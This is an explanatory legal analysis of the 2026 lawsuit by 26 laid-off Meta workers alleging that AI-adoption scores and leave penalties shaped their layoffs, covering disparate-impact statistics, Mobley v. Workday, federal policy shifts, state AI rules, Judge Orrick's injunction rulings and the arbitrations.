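Leave-takers are laid off at about double the rate of everyone else. Comparing this result with a random draw helps show whether chance could explain it. If the company had drawn the 100 names at random, the list would include 10 leave-takers on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical variation between draws) of about 2.8. The actual number is 8 above the average, or about 2.8 standard deviations.

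The Supreme Court said in *Hazelwood* (1977) that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation. Random draws would produce a gap this large less than once in 100 layoffs, so most courts would probably accept it as statistically significant.

But the same figures pass the *four-fifths rule*, from guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978. Under this rule, a group's success rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the most successful group's rate. In a layoff, success means keeping the job. The leave-takers' retention rate of 82% is about nine-tenths of the other employees' rate of 90.9%, comfortably above the threshold.

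The rule is poorly suited to a layoff of one employee in ten. If the company laid off 9.1% of everyone else, it would have to lay off more than 27% of leave-takers, about three times that rate, before their retention rate fell below the threshold.

Judges treat the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), Black police officers challenged a drug test that more than 98% of them had passed, compared with more than 99% of white officers. The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts and nearby states, held that the officers had shown a disparate impact because the difference was statistically significant, even though their pass rate was well above four-fifths of the white officers' rate. Meta could cite the rule in its defense, but an arbitrator would have good reason to give it little weight.

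### What could explain the gap

Even a significant gap does not show that a score caused it. Suppose the company has only a games unit, where it cuts 30% of the staff, and an advertising unit, where it cuts 5%. If a larger share of the games staff had taken leave, that difference could produce a gap across the company even if no score was used.

| Unit | Leave-takers laid off | Others laid off |
|---|---|---|
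| Games | 14 of 40 (35%) | 46 of 160 (29%) |
| Advertising | 4 of 60 (7%) | 36 of 740 (5%) |
| Whole company | 18 of 100 (18%) | 82 of 900 (9%) |

Within each unit, leave-takers were laid off only slightly more often than their colleagues. If each unit had chosen at random, about 15 leave-takers would have lost their jobs on average. The actual number was 18, only about one standard deviation higher. Most of the company-wide gap arose because the company cut games more heavily.

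This matters because Meta says that its leaders chose people within separate units, and that it cut nearly 40% of the team of Doe 26, one of the scientists on a visa. A fair analysis would compare people within those units and then combine the results. Data from a single team would rarely be conclusive. If a team of 100 included ten leave-takers, and two of them and eight of the others were laid off, the layoff rates would be 20% for leave-takers and 9% for the rest, but the gap would be only about 1.1 standard deviations.

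The 26 plaintiffs chose to join the case, so their layoffs are not statistical evidence that Meta cut workers who took leave at a higher rate than others. Suppose 8,000 of Meta's roughly 80,000 employees had taken leave, and Meta laid them off at the same 10% rate as everyone else. About 800 leave-takers would have lost their jobs, and any 26 of them could have brought this lawsuit.

### From leave-takers to women

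To use Title VII, the workers would have to show that the gap in layoff rates between leave-takers and other employees also produces a gap between women and men. In the invented company of 1,000, suppose 350 employees are women and 60 of the 100 leave-takers are women. If the company lays off 11 of those 60 women and 26 of the 290 other women, it lays off 37 of 350 women, or 10.6%. It also lays off 63 of the 650 men, or 9.7%.

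The gap has shrunk to less than half a standard deviation, although employees who took leave still lose their jobs at twice the rate of those who didn't. Most of the women took no leave, and 40 men did. The four fathers among the Meta plaintiffs have leave claims of their own, but it is harder to prove that penalizing leave harms women when many fathers at the company also take leave.

The women could instead compare employees affected by pregnancy or childbirth with everyone else. This would probably show a larger gap, but some judges are wary of it. In *Stout v. Baxter Healthcare* (2002), the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, rejected a disparate-impact claim by a new employee whom the company fired for missing more than three days of work after a miscarriage. The court thought her argument would turn the ban on pregnancy discrimination into a guarantee of medical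 leave.

That objection is weaker at Meta. Stout was still on probation and had no right to the time off, while other laws already protected much of the Meta mothers' leave. The mothers would be asking Meta not to penalize leave they were already entitled to take, which would not create a new right to leave.

A disability comparison would be less diluted because many people who take long medical leave have a disability. But it would be harder to carry out, since an employer knows who took medical leave but not which of its other employees have undisclosed disabilities.

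### Which practice caused it

At the first step, the workers must also identify a particular practice. If Meta used several criteria, the workers normally have to show which one caused the gap. The 1991 act makes an exception when workers prove that the parts of a decision-making process are "not capable of separation for analysis". They can then challenge the whole process as one practice.

Congress gave an example in a memorandum that accompanied the act. An employer that uses minimum heights and weights together to measure strength in effect has one requirement, so a worker can challenge both at once. A worker might likewise be able to challenge the alleged "constellation" of systems as a whole if Meta combined output, token usage and ratings into a single score that nobody could separate into its parts. Complexity alone would not be enough. If Meta kept the inputs and a record of how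 much each counted, an analyst could remove each input and see how the ranking changed.

Meta denies that such a score existed and says that people made every choice. Disparate-impact law would still cover the layoffs if that were true. Clara Watson, a Black bank employee, applied for four promotions, and each time her white supervisors chose a white candidate. In her case, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that employees can use disparate-impact law to challenge decisions that depend on supervisors' judgment.

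But decisions by many people are harder to treat as one practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court said that leaving pay and promotions to local managers was not a common policy that could unite about 1.5 million women in one lawsuit. It added that an overall disparity did not identify a specific practice. Meta could make a similar argument about leaders who each chose from a list of eight criteria.

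On this point, the workers would be better off if Meta had used an algorithm. A single formula applied to thousands of people is an obvious practice to challenge, and an expert can rerun it with different inputs. If leaders made the choices separately, the workers' best target is probably the performance ratings, which Meta says it allowed leaders to consider. The workers would have to show that women or people with disabilities received lower ratings, and that this led to their being laid off in the units where leaders relied on ratings.

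### The defense that using AI is a job skill

If an arbitrator found that Meta used AI-adoption scores, its most natural defense at the second step would be that using AI is now part of the job. A company that wants its engineers to write most of their code with AI can reasonably prefer people who are good at it, and *Griggs* allows tests of skills that a job requires. Meta could make this argument while still denying that it used such scores.

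The defense is stronger for a measure of skill than for a count of tokens. Meta would need evidence that heavy users of AI did better work, such as a comparison of engineers' token usage with the quality of the code they wrote later. A comparison with their performance ratings might prove little. If managers gave credit for using AI, as the workers allege, heavier users would get better ratings even if their work was no better.

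Even a valid measure of skill would not necessarily justify counting weeks of leave. An engineer who used the tools expertly until she went on maternity leave could have a lower total than a colleague who used them badly for the whole period. Meta could learn little about her skill from that total, because it reflects her absence. Meta would have a better argument if the tools had changed so much during her leave that she could no longer use them well.

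At the third step, the workers could propose dividing each person's output by weeks worked, the correction that helped Ben, the engineer who was on leave for 12 of 26 weeks. This takes little effort and gives a better estimate of how fast someone works, so it seems at least as useful to the employer. For AI skills, Meta could have waited to score people returning from leave until they had time to learn the tools.

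Meta could reply that it never refused this alternative, because nobody proposed it before the layoff. Under the statute, an employer is liable on this ground only if it refused the alternative. But employees cannot suggest a correction to a selection method that their employer has not shown them, and an arbitrator might be reluctant to let Meta benefit from not having disclosed its method.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

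The most advanced American case on AI and disparate impact is *Mobley v. Workday*, in the same federal district as the Meta lawsuit. Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's recruitment software rejected him for more than 100 positions. He and other applicants say the software screens out people who are Black, over 40 or disabled. The court has not yet decided whether it does.

Workday first argued that the laws did not apply because it was not the applicants' employer. According to Maynard Nexsen, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers that bought its software. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California then provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. More than 15,000 people have joined.

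Lin made several rulings in 2026 that bear on the Meta case. On March 6, she held that job applicants can bring impact claims under federal age discrimination law, according to HR Dive. In the same order, she dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not explain how the software discriminated against people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs amended the complaint to allege that the software picked up signs of illness such as medical leave and gaps in employment.

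This is close to the Meta workers' theory that productivity figures act as proxies. Lin allowed the amended claim on June 22 on procedural grounds. Workday had objected that the plaintiffs lacked permission to add the new allegations, and Lin found that they had it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The Meta workers therefore can't cite the order as a ruling that penalizing signs of medical leave violates the ADA.

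A different part of the June order may help them more. Lin let the applicants use California's discrimination law wherever they lived, because they alleged that Workday designed and ran its software from its California headquarters. Meta is also based in California, so a plaintiff in Florida, where state law offers little, could argue that Meta scored and selected her from California and that the state's broader protections apply. But the order decided only that the applicants had alleged enough to continue, and an arbitrator could see Meta's layoff differently if a leader in another state chose the plaintiff.

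Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately on the age question, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs then asked to represent wider classes of applicants.

Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its two filings. Workday says there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people, and that the employers' own recruiters made the decisions. It also says that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not. An individual rejection therefore reveals little about the software, though rejection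 rates may still have differed between the two groups of employers. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The Meta workers avoid some of these difficulties. Meta was their employer, so they do not have to argue that it acted as an employer's agent or sort through the choices of hundreds of companies. Meta should also know the sex, leave history and ratings of everyone it considered. In *Mobley*, Workday says the plaintiffs' expert could not analyze age at all because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

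The applicants have a large advantage because they can pursue a shared claim in open court. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that Workday's motion would split the collective action into individual suits. The 26 Meta workers are already proceeding individually, and each may need an expert to analyze much the same data.

### The federal retreat from impact cases

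The federal government once supported this kind of claim. The EEOC backed Mobley against Workday's attempt to dismiss his case, citing guidance on AI and disparate impact that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to stop giving priority to disparate-impact cases. In September 2025, the EEOC told its staff to close every investigation based on disparate impact.

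One of those investigations concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. Cross said that Amazon's quotas left drivers no time for bathroom breaks, and that this harmed women more than men. She sued the EEOC for dropping her case. As Maatman and colleagues recount, a judge ruled in November 2025 that she had no standing to challenge the agency's decision, but suggested that she could sue Amazon herself.

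Likewise, a Meta worker who files a disparate-impact charge with the EEOC can expect the agency to close it without investigating, but can still pursue the claim. The worker loses the help of an investigator who could demand company-wide records, which would have been especially useful to someone arbitrating alone.

The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. The office argued that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, and so push them to make decisions based on race. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports three limits that the office proposed:

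- An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.
- Workers would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity, ruling out other causes.
- Any alternative they proposed would have to serve the employer's purpose equally well.

Under the first limit, Meta could probably defend even a crude count of tokens. The workers would have a stronger argument that Meta could have used an alternative measure, because output per week worked is arguably more useful than a total that includes weeks of leave.

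*DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that the opinion does not change Title VII or bind the courts, and that private plaintiffs may still bring impact claims. Meta can ask arbitrators to adopt the opinion's reasoning, but they would have to set aside a test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1991. Morenoff (2026) attacks the doctrine more broadly, arguing that the part of Title VII the Supreme Court cited in *Griggs* does not support it. That is a respectable argument about the 1964 act, but it has less force now that the test has been in the statute for 35 years.

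The constitutional objection is also weaker in this case than in one about race. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the opinion focuses on racial discrimination. The Constitution restricts decisions based on race more tightly than those based on sex, and much more tightly than those based on disability. Meta could also have adjusted its scores to account for leave without considering anyone's sex.

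The EEOC has continued to withdraw its older guidance. On June 30, it rescinded two documents that were nearly 40 years old, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In October, it sent the White House a proposal to drop its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would not necessarily hurt the Meta workers, because the rule makes a layoff gap look smaller than it is.

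### State and city rules on automated decisions

Among the newer rules, California's regulations on automated-decision systems are the most useful to the workers. They cover even systems that only assist a human decision, so Meta cannot avoid them just by showing that a leader approved every name. If a director used a dashboard's AI-adoption labels to decide between two engineers, the dashboard could count as such a system.

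The definition of an automated-decision system generally excludes ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and databases, unless they make the decision. A leader who sorted a spreadsheet by managers' ratings probably did not use an automated-decision system.

The workers also accuse Meta of failing to test its systems for bias. The California regulations do not require such testing, but they make it relevant evidence. An employer can defend itself by showing that it tested a system well and acted on the results, and a worker can point to the employer's failure to do so. Carlton Fields describes a California requirement to audit such systems as only proposed, in a bill, AB 1018.

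Even if Meta tested its systems, the workers might not see the results. In *Mobley*, a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could withhold its bias tests because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. An employer that withholds its tests on this ground would have difficulty relying on them as a defense.

An Illinois law fits a layoff more directly. Since January 1, 2026, it has banned employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against employees, and the ban expressly covers discharge. Employers must also tell employees when they use AI for such decisions. An Illinois plaintiff could therefore have a claim over the missing notice even if Meta would have chosen the same people without AI.

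Illinois law also protects people with family responsibilities, so a father there might argue that an AI score harmed caregivers. He would not have to show that it harmed men or women as a group. But the law applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A simple count of code commits, or of the AI tokens a worker used, would probably not qualify.

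New York City's Local Law 144 is a weaker basis for a claim. It requires an independent bias audit before an employer uses an automated tool to screen people for a job or a promotion. The law does not mention layoffs, so plaintiffs in New York would have trouble showing that Meta needed an audit before choosing whom to dismiss. They might have a better argument if Meta used the same scores to decide promotions there, because the law could then have required an audit of those scores.

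Such an audit might still have missed the problem the workers describe, because the law requires auditors to compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by disability or leave. In the invented company of 1,000, an auditor would have found that women and men lost their jobs at nearly the same rate. Mills reports that employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticized the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit.

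## How the court has ruled on stopping the layoffs

The workers asked Judge William Orrick only to protect their jobs while arbitrators decided whether Meta had broken any of these laws. He refused them an emergency order on July 17, 2026, four days after they sued, and said on August 24 that they were unlikely to get a longer-lasting one. They came closest to winning protection for the four plaintiffs with Meta-sponsored visas, because an arbitrator who later rules for those four cannot restore their right to live in the United States.

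### The test for a temporary order

Federal judges apply essentially the same test to a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court set it out in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar near whales off Southern California. Anyone who wants such an order must show four things:

1. They are likely to win the underlying case.
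2. They are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of equities favors them, which mostly means that they would suffer more without the order than the other side would suffer with it.
4. The order would be in the public interest.

In a 2026 case applying this test, the US District Court for the District of Columbia repeated that these remedies are "extraordinary" and that the person asking for one must make a "clear showing".

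Before the Supreme Court ruled in *Winter* that irreparable harm must be likely, the Ninth Circuit sometimes granted injunctions when it was merely possible. MLex's summary of the brief Meta filed on August 10 says that "the court also found" a mere possibility insufficient. Meta was probably citing older law rather than a new ruling by Orrick, because the quoted words closely follow a 2009 Supreme Court decision, *Nken v. Holder*.

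The Ninth Circuit still has a more lenient version of the first requirement. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), an environmental group wanted to stop the Forest Service from letting loggers cut burned trees in a Montana forest. The court held that a plaintiff who raises "serious questions going to the merits" can get an injunction without showing that they will probably win, but only if the balance of hardships tips *sharply* in their favor. They must still show that irreparable harm is likely and that an injunction is in the public interest.

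Suppose a judge thinks a worker has about a 40% chance of winning, though judges don't normally use percentages. The worker fails the ordinary test because she is not likely to win. In the Ninth Circuit, she could still get an injunction if losing her job would cause her irreparable harm and keeping her on the payroll would cost her employer little. She would not get one if both sides had about the same amount to lose.

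### What Orrick decided about the merits

Orrick's findings on July 17, as Sellers and Manatt describe them, were these:

| Requirement | Orrick's finding |
|---|---|
| Likely to win, or serious questions | Serious questions, but no likelihood of success |
| Irreparable harm | Not shown at this stage; likely for the four visa holders, but he needed more information |
| Balance of equities | Did not favor the workers |
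| Public interest | Did not favor the workers |

The two sides had submitted conflicting declarations. Linh Doan denied on Meta's behalf that AI had any part in choosing whom to lay off. The workers had no direct knowledge of how Meta chose, and Orrick wrote that they "were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports that Orrick considered himself bound to take Meta at its word because the workers had no evidence to rebut it.

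The judge accepted Doan's account only to decide whether to step in immediately, not as a finding that it was true. In the same order, Black reports, he wrote that discovery in the arbitrations (the exchange of evidence between the two sides) would be needed to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

Orrick denied emergency relief and found that the case raised serious questions, but he did not decide whether Meta discriminated against anyone. He ruled before the workers could examine Meta's internal records. The Supreme Court held in *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981) that a judge's conclusions at this stage do not bind the court at trial, and here the arbitrators will make their own decisions. Carlton Fields calls the ruling a win for Meta in "the first battle".

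The workers' lawyers emphasized the other half of the finding, saying in a news release that Black quotes that the order "confirms that the core of this case is moving forward". This is a generous reading, since the arbitrations would have gone ahead whatever Orrick decided. But the finding had some practical value, because plaintiffs who could show a sharp enough imbalance of hardship could still use the Ninth Circuit's more lenient standard.

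Orrick also said he might change his mind if the workers produced evidence about "whether and how AI was used in an improper manner". That would be hard because they had known little about how Meta used AI when they sued, and they had about five weeks until the next hearing. They knew much more about how their managers had treated their leave. The engineer who says his manager marked him down for "broken time" could win a leave claim without proving that Meta used AI.

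Making AI so central to their complaint may have made it harder for the workers to show a likelihood of success. It is unclear whether Orrick considered the leave claims separately from the allegations about software. Even if he had thought the engineer was likely to win, the engineer would still have needed to show irreparable harm.

A layoff is much easier to stop when the employer's reasons are public, as a case from the previous fall shows. During the federal government shutdown of October 2025, unions asked the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), where Orrick also sits, to block layoffs of government employees. Judge Susan Illston granted a temporary restraining order. Her order quotes an official statement that the planned steps would "not be necessary" if Democrats in Congress did not trigger a shutdown. The unions could therefore argue about whether that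 reason was lawful without first having to find out what it was, whereas Meta and its workers disagree about the reason for their layoffs.

### The four harms that Orrick thought arbitrators could remedy

At the hearing on July 16, the workers' lawyers argued that the layoffs would cause the workers losses that no later award could make up for. "There's no do-over for bonding with a new baby or giving birth," one of the lawyers, Barbara Cowan, told Orrick, according to Wiessner. Meta replied that these were ordinary losses that workers could recover in arbitration.

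Orrick mostly agreed with Meta. In a passage quoted in MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026), he wrote that he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off", but he did not find that the plaintiffs "have suffered or will suffer irreparable harm".

Courts have long been reluctant to treat losing a job as irreparable harm. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a government employee tried to stop her agency from dismissing her while she challenged the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that her lost income and damaged reputation fell far short of irreparable harm, though it allowed for exceptional cases. Sellers reports that Orrick cited earlier rulings involving Hawaiian Airlines and the University of Arizona. The airline ruling was probably *O'Hailpin v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2022), in which a judge refused to protect the jobs of employees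 who objected to a COVID-19 vaccine requirement.

The workers claimed five kinds of irreparable harm, and Orrick held that damages, back pay or similar relief could make up for four of them.

Federal law generally lets laid-off workers stay on their employer's health plan for up to 18 months, but they may have to pay up to 102% of its full cost. If a plan costs $2,000 a month and the employer had been paying $1,700, the worker's share could rise from $300 to $2,040. Over nine months of arbitration she would pay an extra $15,660, which an arbitrator could order Meta to reimburse.

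That works only if she can afford the payments in the meantime. If she can't and goes without treatment, money will not undo the damage to her health. The First Circuit accepted an argument like this in *United Steelworkers v. Textron* (1987), where a company had stopped paying for its retirees' health insurance. The court thought it obvious that many retirees lived on fixed incomes and would need medical care they could not easily pay for.

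Meta's engineers and managers can probably afford a few months of premiums more easily than Textron's retirees could. Still, health insurance seems the most debatable of the four. A plaintiff in the middle of treatment might have had a good argument if she could show that she would have to stop it. The lawyers' general point that coverage matters during pregnancy was not enough for Orrick.

The workers also stood to lose any protected leave they had left. Federal law lets parents take leave to bond with a baby only within a year of the birth, so an arbitrator who gave a mother her job back in late 2027 could not also restore that leave.

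A parent who is laid off can still stay home, however. She loses her pay during leave, if Meta was providing any, and the right to return to her job afterward. An arbitrator can compensate her for both. Cowan's argument is stronger for a mother who has to start a new job six weeks after giving birth because she needs the income. No award can give her back the time she would have had with her baby, so Orrick's answer is less satisfactory for her than for someone who lost only leave pay.

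The loss of unvested shares was the easiest harm for Orrick to reject. Technology companies often pay employees partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, in installments. Someone who leaves before a vesting date usually forfeits the shares that haven't vested. If a worker would have received 100 shares in November, an arbitrator can award their value in money, though the two sides might dispute which day's share price to use.

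The workers' lawyers said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that "once these separations are final, the harms are irreversible". This is partly true, because a company that lays off 8,000 people reorganizes to work without them, and after a year a plaintiff's team might no longer exist. An arbitrator can order reinstatement, but might award future lost pay instead if no suitable job remains.

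If the difficulty of reversing a dismissal were enough to show irreparable harm, almost anyone who lost a job could claim it, and *Sampson* would mean very little. The workers needed to show that reinstatement would be unusually difficult for them, or that future pay would be a poor substitute.

Orrick applied the same reasoning to the equities and the public interest. Since he thought arbitration could make up for the workers' losses, he did not think their hardship outweighed the burden on Meta. Most of them therefore could not use the more lenient standard, which requires the balance of hardships to tip sharply in their favor.

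### Why the four visa holders were different

"Loss of immigration is different," Orrick wrote. Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reports that, at the July 16 hearing, he had already said he would look more closely at the four workers whose visas Meta sponsored.

A worker on such a visa is allowed to live in the country because a particular employer has sponsored them. When the job ends, they have up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change to a different immigration status or leave. The government can shorten this grace period at its discretion, and Sellers notes that the worker cannot work during it. *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US* (Chowdhury, 2026) adds that those who do not find a new sponsor in time risk losing their lawful status.

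An arbitrator has authority over Meta but not over immigration officials. Suppose Doe 9, the designer, had to leave the country in September and won her arbitration the next summer. The arbitrator could award her a year's pay and order Meta to take her back. Meta might then have to sponsor her again, and the government would have to approve it. She might also have sold her home or taken her children out of school, and back pay would cover little of this.

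Meta's lawyers had called the threat to these workers speculative. This was a reasonable point, because any of the four might have found a new sponsor. The workers had also known about the layoffs since May 20, so someone whose employment ended on July 22 had nine weeks' paid notice and then a grace period of up to 60 days, or about four months in total, to find another job.

Orrick rejected Meta's description anyway. According to Manatt, he wrote that the immigration consequences "likely constitute irreparable harm and may warrant injunctive relief". He seems to have been right, because *Winter* requires that harm be likely, not certain, and finding an employer within 60 days who is willing to sponsor a visa is much harder than finding a job.

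The balance of hardships also favored these four much more strongly. An injunction would have required Meta to keep paying four people and sponsoring their visas for some months, a small cost for a company planning to spend at least $125 billion on AI that year. If Orrick still saw serious questions in their cases, the four had a realistic chance of meeting the Ninth Circuit's more lenient standard.

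But he did not immediately grant them an order. He said he lacked the information to decide, and told Meta to explain "how and why" it had selected Does 4, 9, 15 and 26.

### What Meta's explanation changed

The explanation was due on July 23. Any of the four who lost their jobs in the first separations, on July 22, would already have been in the grace period when Meta filed it. Wiessner reports that some of the 26 were to leave later in July or in August, so they may have had more time.

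According to CXM, Doan said in the declaration that the four were selected because of job level, performance or missing skills. These reasons were relevant to whether the four were likely to win, but not to whether losing a visa was irreparable. Orrick could therefore accept everything Doan said and still think the four faced the most serious harm in the case.

The declaration probably hurt the four workers' chances of an injunction. Meta had previously offered only a general denial, but now it had given specific, lawful reasons under oath. To show that serious questions remained about their selection, the workers needed some reason to doubt Meta's explanations.

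Doe 4 could have made an argument that did not require disproving Doan's account of AI. Because he was on leave when Meta notified him, Meta may have to prove that it would have laid him off anyway. The Supreme Court held in *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) that whoever must prove something at trial must also prove it at the injunction stage. Doe 4 could therefore have argued that Meta needed to show how his performance compared with that of the colleagues it kept, not just assert that theirs was better. It is unclear whether his lawyers made this argument.

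Doe 26 could cite her recent return from leave, but Meta had also laid off colleagues of hers who had not taken leave. Doe 15's claim was the hardest to support because Meta says his low rating came before his health condition.

### The August 24 hearing

Orrick said in July that he would probably rule on the preliminary injunction in August, according to Allwork.Space. At the hearing on August 24, he said the workers were unlikely to get it. Miller reports that the record did not persuade Orrick that the workers were likely to succeed on the merits. Orrick also thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, where they could ask for the independent audit of Meta's layoff decisions that they had sought from him.

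This was consistent with his July ruling. He had asked for evidence about how Meta used AI, and the most important new evidence known to have reached him was a declaration from Meta that it hadn't used AI to select anyone. He also seems to have accepted at least part of Meta's argument that the workers could get what they wanted from arbitrators.

The fact that the dispute could go to arbitration did not by itself prevent the judge from acting. In *Toyo Tire v. Continental Tire* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge may issue a temporary injunction in a dispute that belongs in arbitration if necessary to keep the arbitration meaningful. The person asking must still meet the usual test for an injunction. Arbitration remains meaningful for a worker who wants back pay, even if the job ends first. A visa holder who wants to stay in the country has a much better argument that a ruling next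 year would come too late.

The workers' position had also worsened since July because many of their jobs had ended. An order to undo a completed act is harder to get than an order to prevent one. The Ninth Circuit said in *Garcia v. Google* (2015) that the law and facts must *clearly* favor a plaintiff who wants an act undone. The Meta workers could answer that they only wanted to restore the status quo, meaning their employment before the layoff. Ninth Circuit judges often define the status quo as the last situation both sides accepted.

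It is unclear whether Orrick still thought the workers had raised serious questions, or what he intended to do about the four visa holders. If he found that the four were not likely to succeed, they would lose under the ordinary test. To rule against them under the more lenient test, he would also have had to find that Meta's explanations had answered the serious questions or that the four failed another requirement.

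### After the hearing

At the August 24 hearing, Orrick said how he expected to rule, but judges occasionally change their minds before issuing a written decision. News coverage through early December 2026 mentions no written ruling on the injunction, nor any appeal, dismissal or settlement. Orrick may have ruled since the hearing without attracting attention, especially if he ruled as he had said he would.

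If Orrick denied the injunction, the workers could appeal immediately, generally within 30 days. They normally could not have appealed the July ruling, because denials of temporary restraining orders are usually not appealable. The Ninth Circuit would give Orrick considerable latitude in weighing the evidence and the hardships, but would look more closely at whether he applied the correct legal test.

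A denial would leave the federal court little to decide, because the workers had asked it only for temporary relief. The arbitrations would continue regardless. Orrick might pause the lawsuit until they finish. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Spizzirri* (2024) that courts must generally do so when a dispute belongs in arbitration and one side asks for a pause.

An injunction would now come too late to protect the visa holders from the 60-day deadline that had led Orrick to consider one. Someone whose job ended on July 22 was 33 days into the grace period at the August hearing and reached the end of it on September 20. Even a worker who stayed on the payroll until August 31 would have reached the limit on October 30. By December, each of the four had presumably found a new sponsor, changed status, left the country or stayed without permission. An injunction could still require Meta to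 rehire them.

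## Arbitration and the evidence of how the list was made

Arbitrators will now decide whether Meta broke the law in choosing the 26 workers for layoff, unless the two sides settle first. Arbitration gives the workers their best chance yet to see how Meta made its list. But each worker has to ask for the records separately and in private, and courts can do little about an arbitrator's mistakes.

### How the individual cases work

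The cases probably follow the American Arbitration Association's *Employment/Workplace Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures* (2026). The current arbitration rules took effect on May 1, 2025. According to the association's summary of the changes, it can now combine several claims that one person brings under the same contract. A plaintiff in Seattle could therefore pursue her federal and state claims in one case, but the change does not let her join her case to anyone else's. The association will also pause a case for up to 90 days, instead of 30, while one side asks a court to intervene.

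The association has separate rules for mass arbitrations, which it has defined as 25 or more similar claims against the same party by people whose lawyers work together. If all 26 workers filed similar claims, they would narrowly qualify. One arbitrator could then settle procedural disputes for the whole group, though each worker would still need a separate decision on whether Meta broke the law.

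An arbitrator can order Meta to hand over documents, answer written questions and make employees available for depositions, which are interviews under oath before the hearing. The arbitrator decides how much of this a case needs. In federal court, each side can normally take up to ten depositions without asking permission. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes document discovery in arbitration as less burdensome than in court. This can reduce the work for both sides, but it may also leave workers without documents they need from Meta.

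The firm also notes that arbitrators are less likely than judges to dismiss a claim before hearing evidence. This could help the Meta workers, who had little evidence about the selection process when they sued.

California workers have some extra protection. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the state's supreme court held that an employer requiring arbitration of claims under California's discrimination law must allow adequate discovery. The arbitrator must also give a written decision and be able to award any remedy a court could.

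Doe 26, one of the scientists on a visa, might ask for drafts of her team's layoff list, her teammates' ratings and her director's messages. Meta would have trouble arguing that these were irrelevant. It could more easily resist a request for data on all 8,000 layoffs, particularly if she relied mainly on her leave claim, which doesn't require a comparison between groups.

A recent trial shows how much more evidence a worker can present in open court than in arbitration. Talia Kennedy, a former Meta product manager, sued the company for discrimination, harassment and wrongful termination. She called 30 current and former employees during a trial of nearly five months, according to Proskauer (2026), the law firm that defended Meta. She sought more than $530 million, and the jury rejected every claim. The workers suing over the layoffs will probably have far fewer witnesses, although Kennedy's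 many witnesses did not win her case.

### What stays confidential

Wiessner reports a warning from Christine Webber, who co-chairs the civil rights and employment practice at the law firm Cohen Milstein and is not involved in the case. A worker might prove that a system produces discriminatory results "left and right", she said, but would "have no way of sharing that information with other employees".

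This is less of a problem within the group of 26, because they share lawyers. If Doe 4's lawyers learn that his director consulted a token dashboard, they will know to ask for the dashboard's records in Doe 9's case, even if they can't reuse the documents themselves. The other 7,970 or so people Meta laid off don't have this advantage, and many may never learn that a useful document exists.

The association's confidentiality rule mainly binds the association and its arbitrators. Whether the workers can talk about their cases depends on Meta's arbitration agreement, any order from the arbitrator and any settlement they sign.

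Some basic results may become public anyway. California requires arbitration providers to publish data on employment cases, including the employer's name, which side won, the amount awarded and the arbitrator's name. The data could eventually show that a worker won $200,000 from Meta, but not whether the worker won because of a biased score or a manager's threat.

News coverage through early December 2026 mentions no hearing or award in any of the 26 cases. That isn't surprising, since the cases are private and only about five months old.

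### Awards and the limits of court review

An arbitrator can generally award whatever a court could under the same law, including back pay, reinstatement and lawyers' fees. An award binds only Meta and the worker who brought the case. If Doe 4's arbitrator finds that Meta's ratings penalized workers for taking leave, Doe 9's arbitrator can reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

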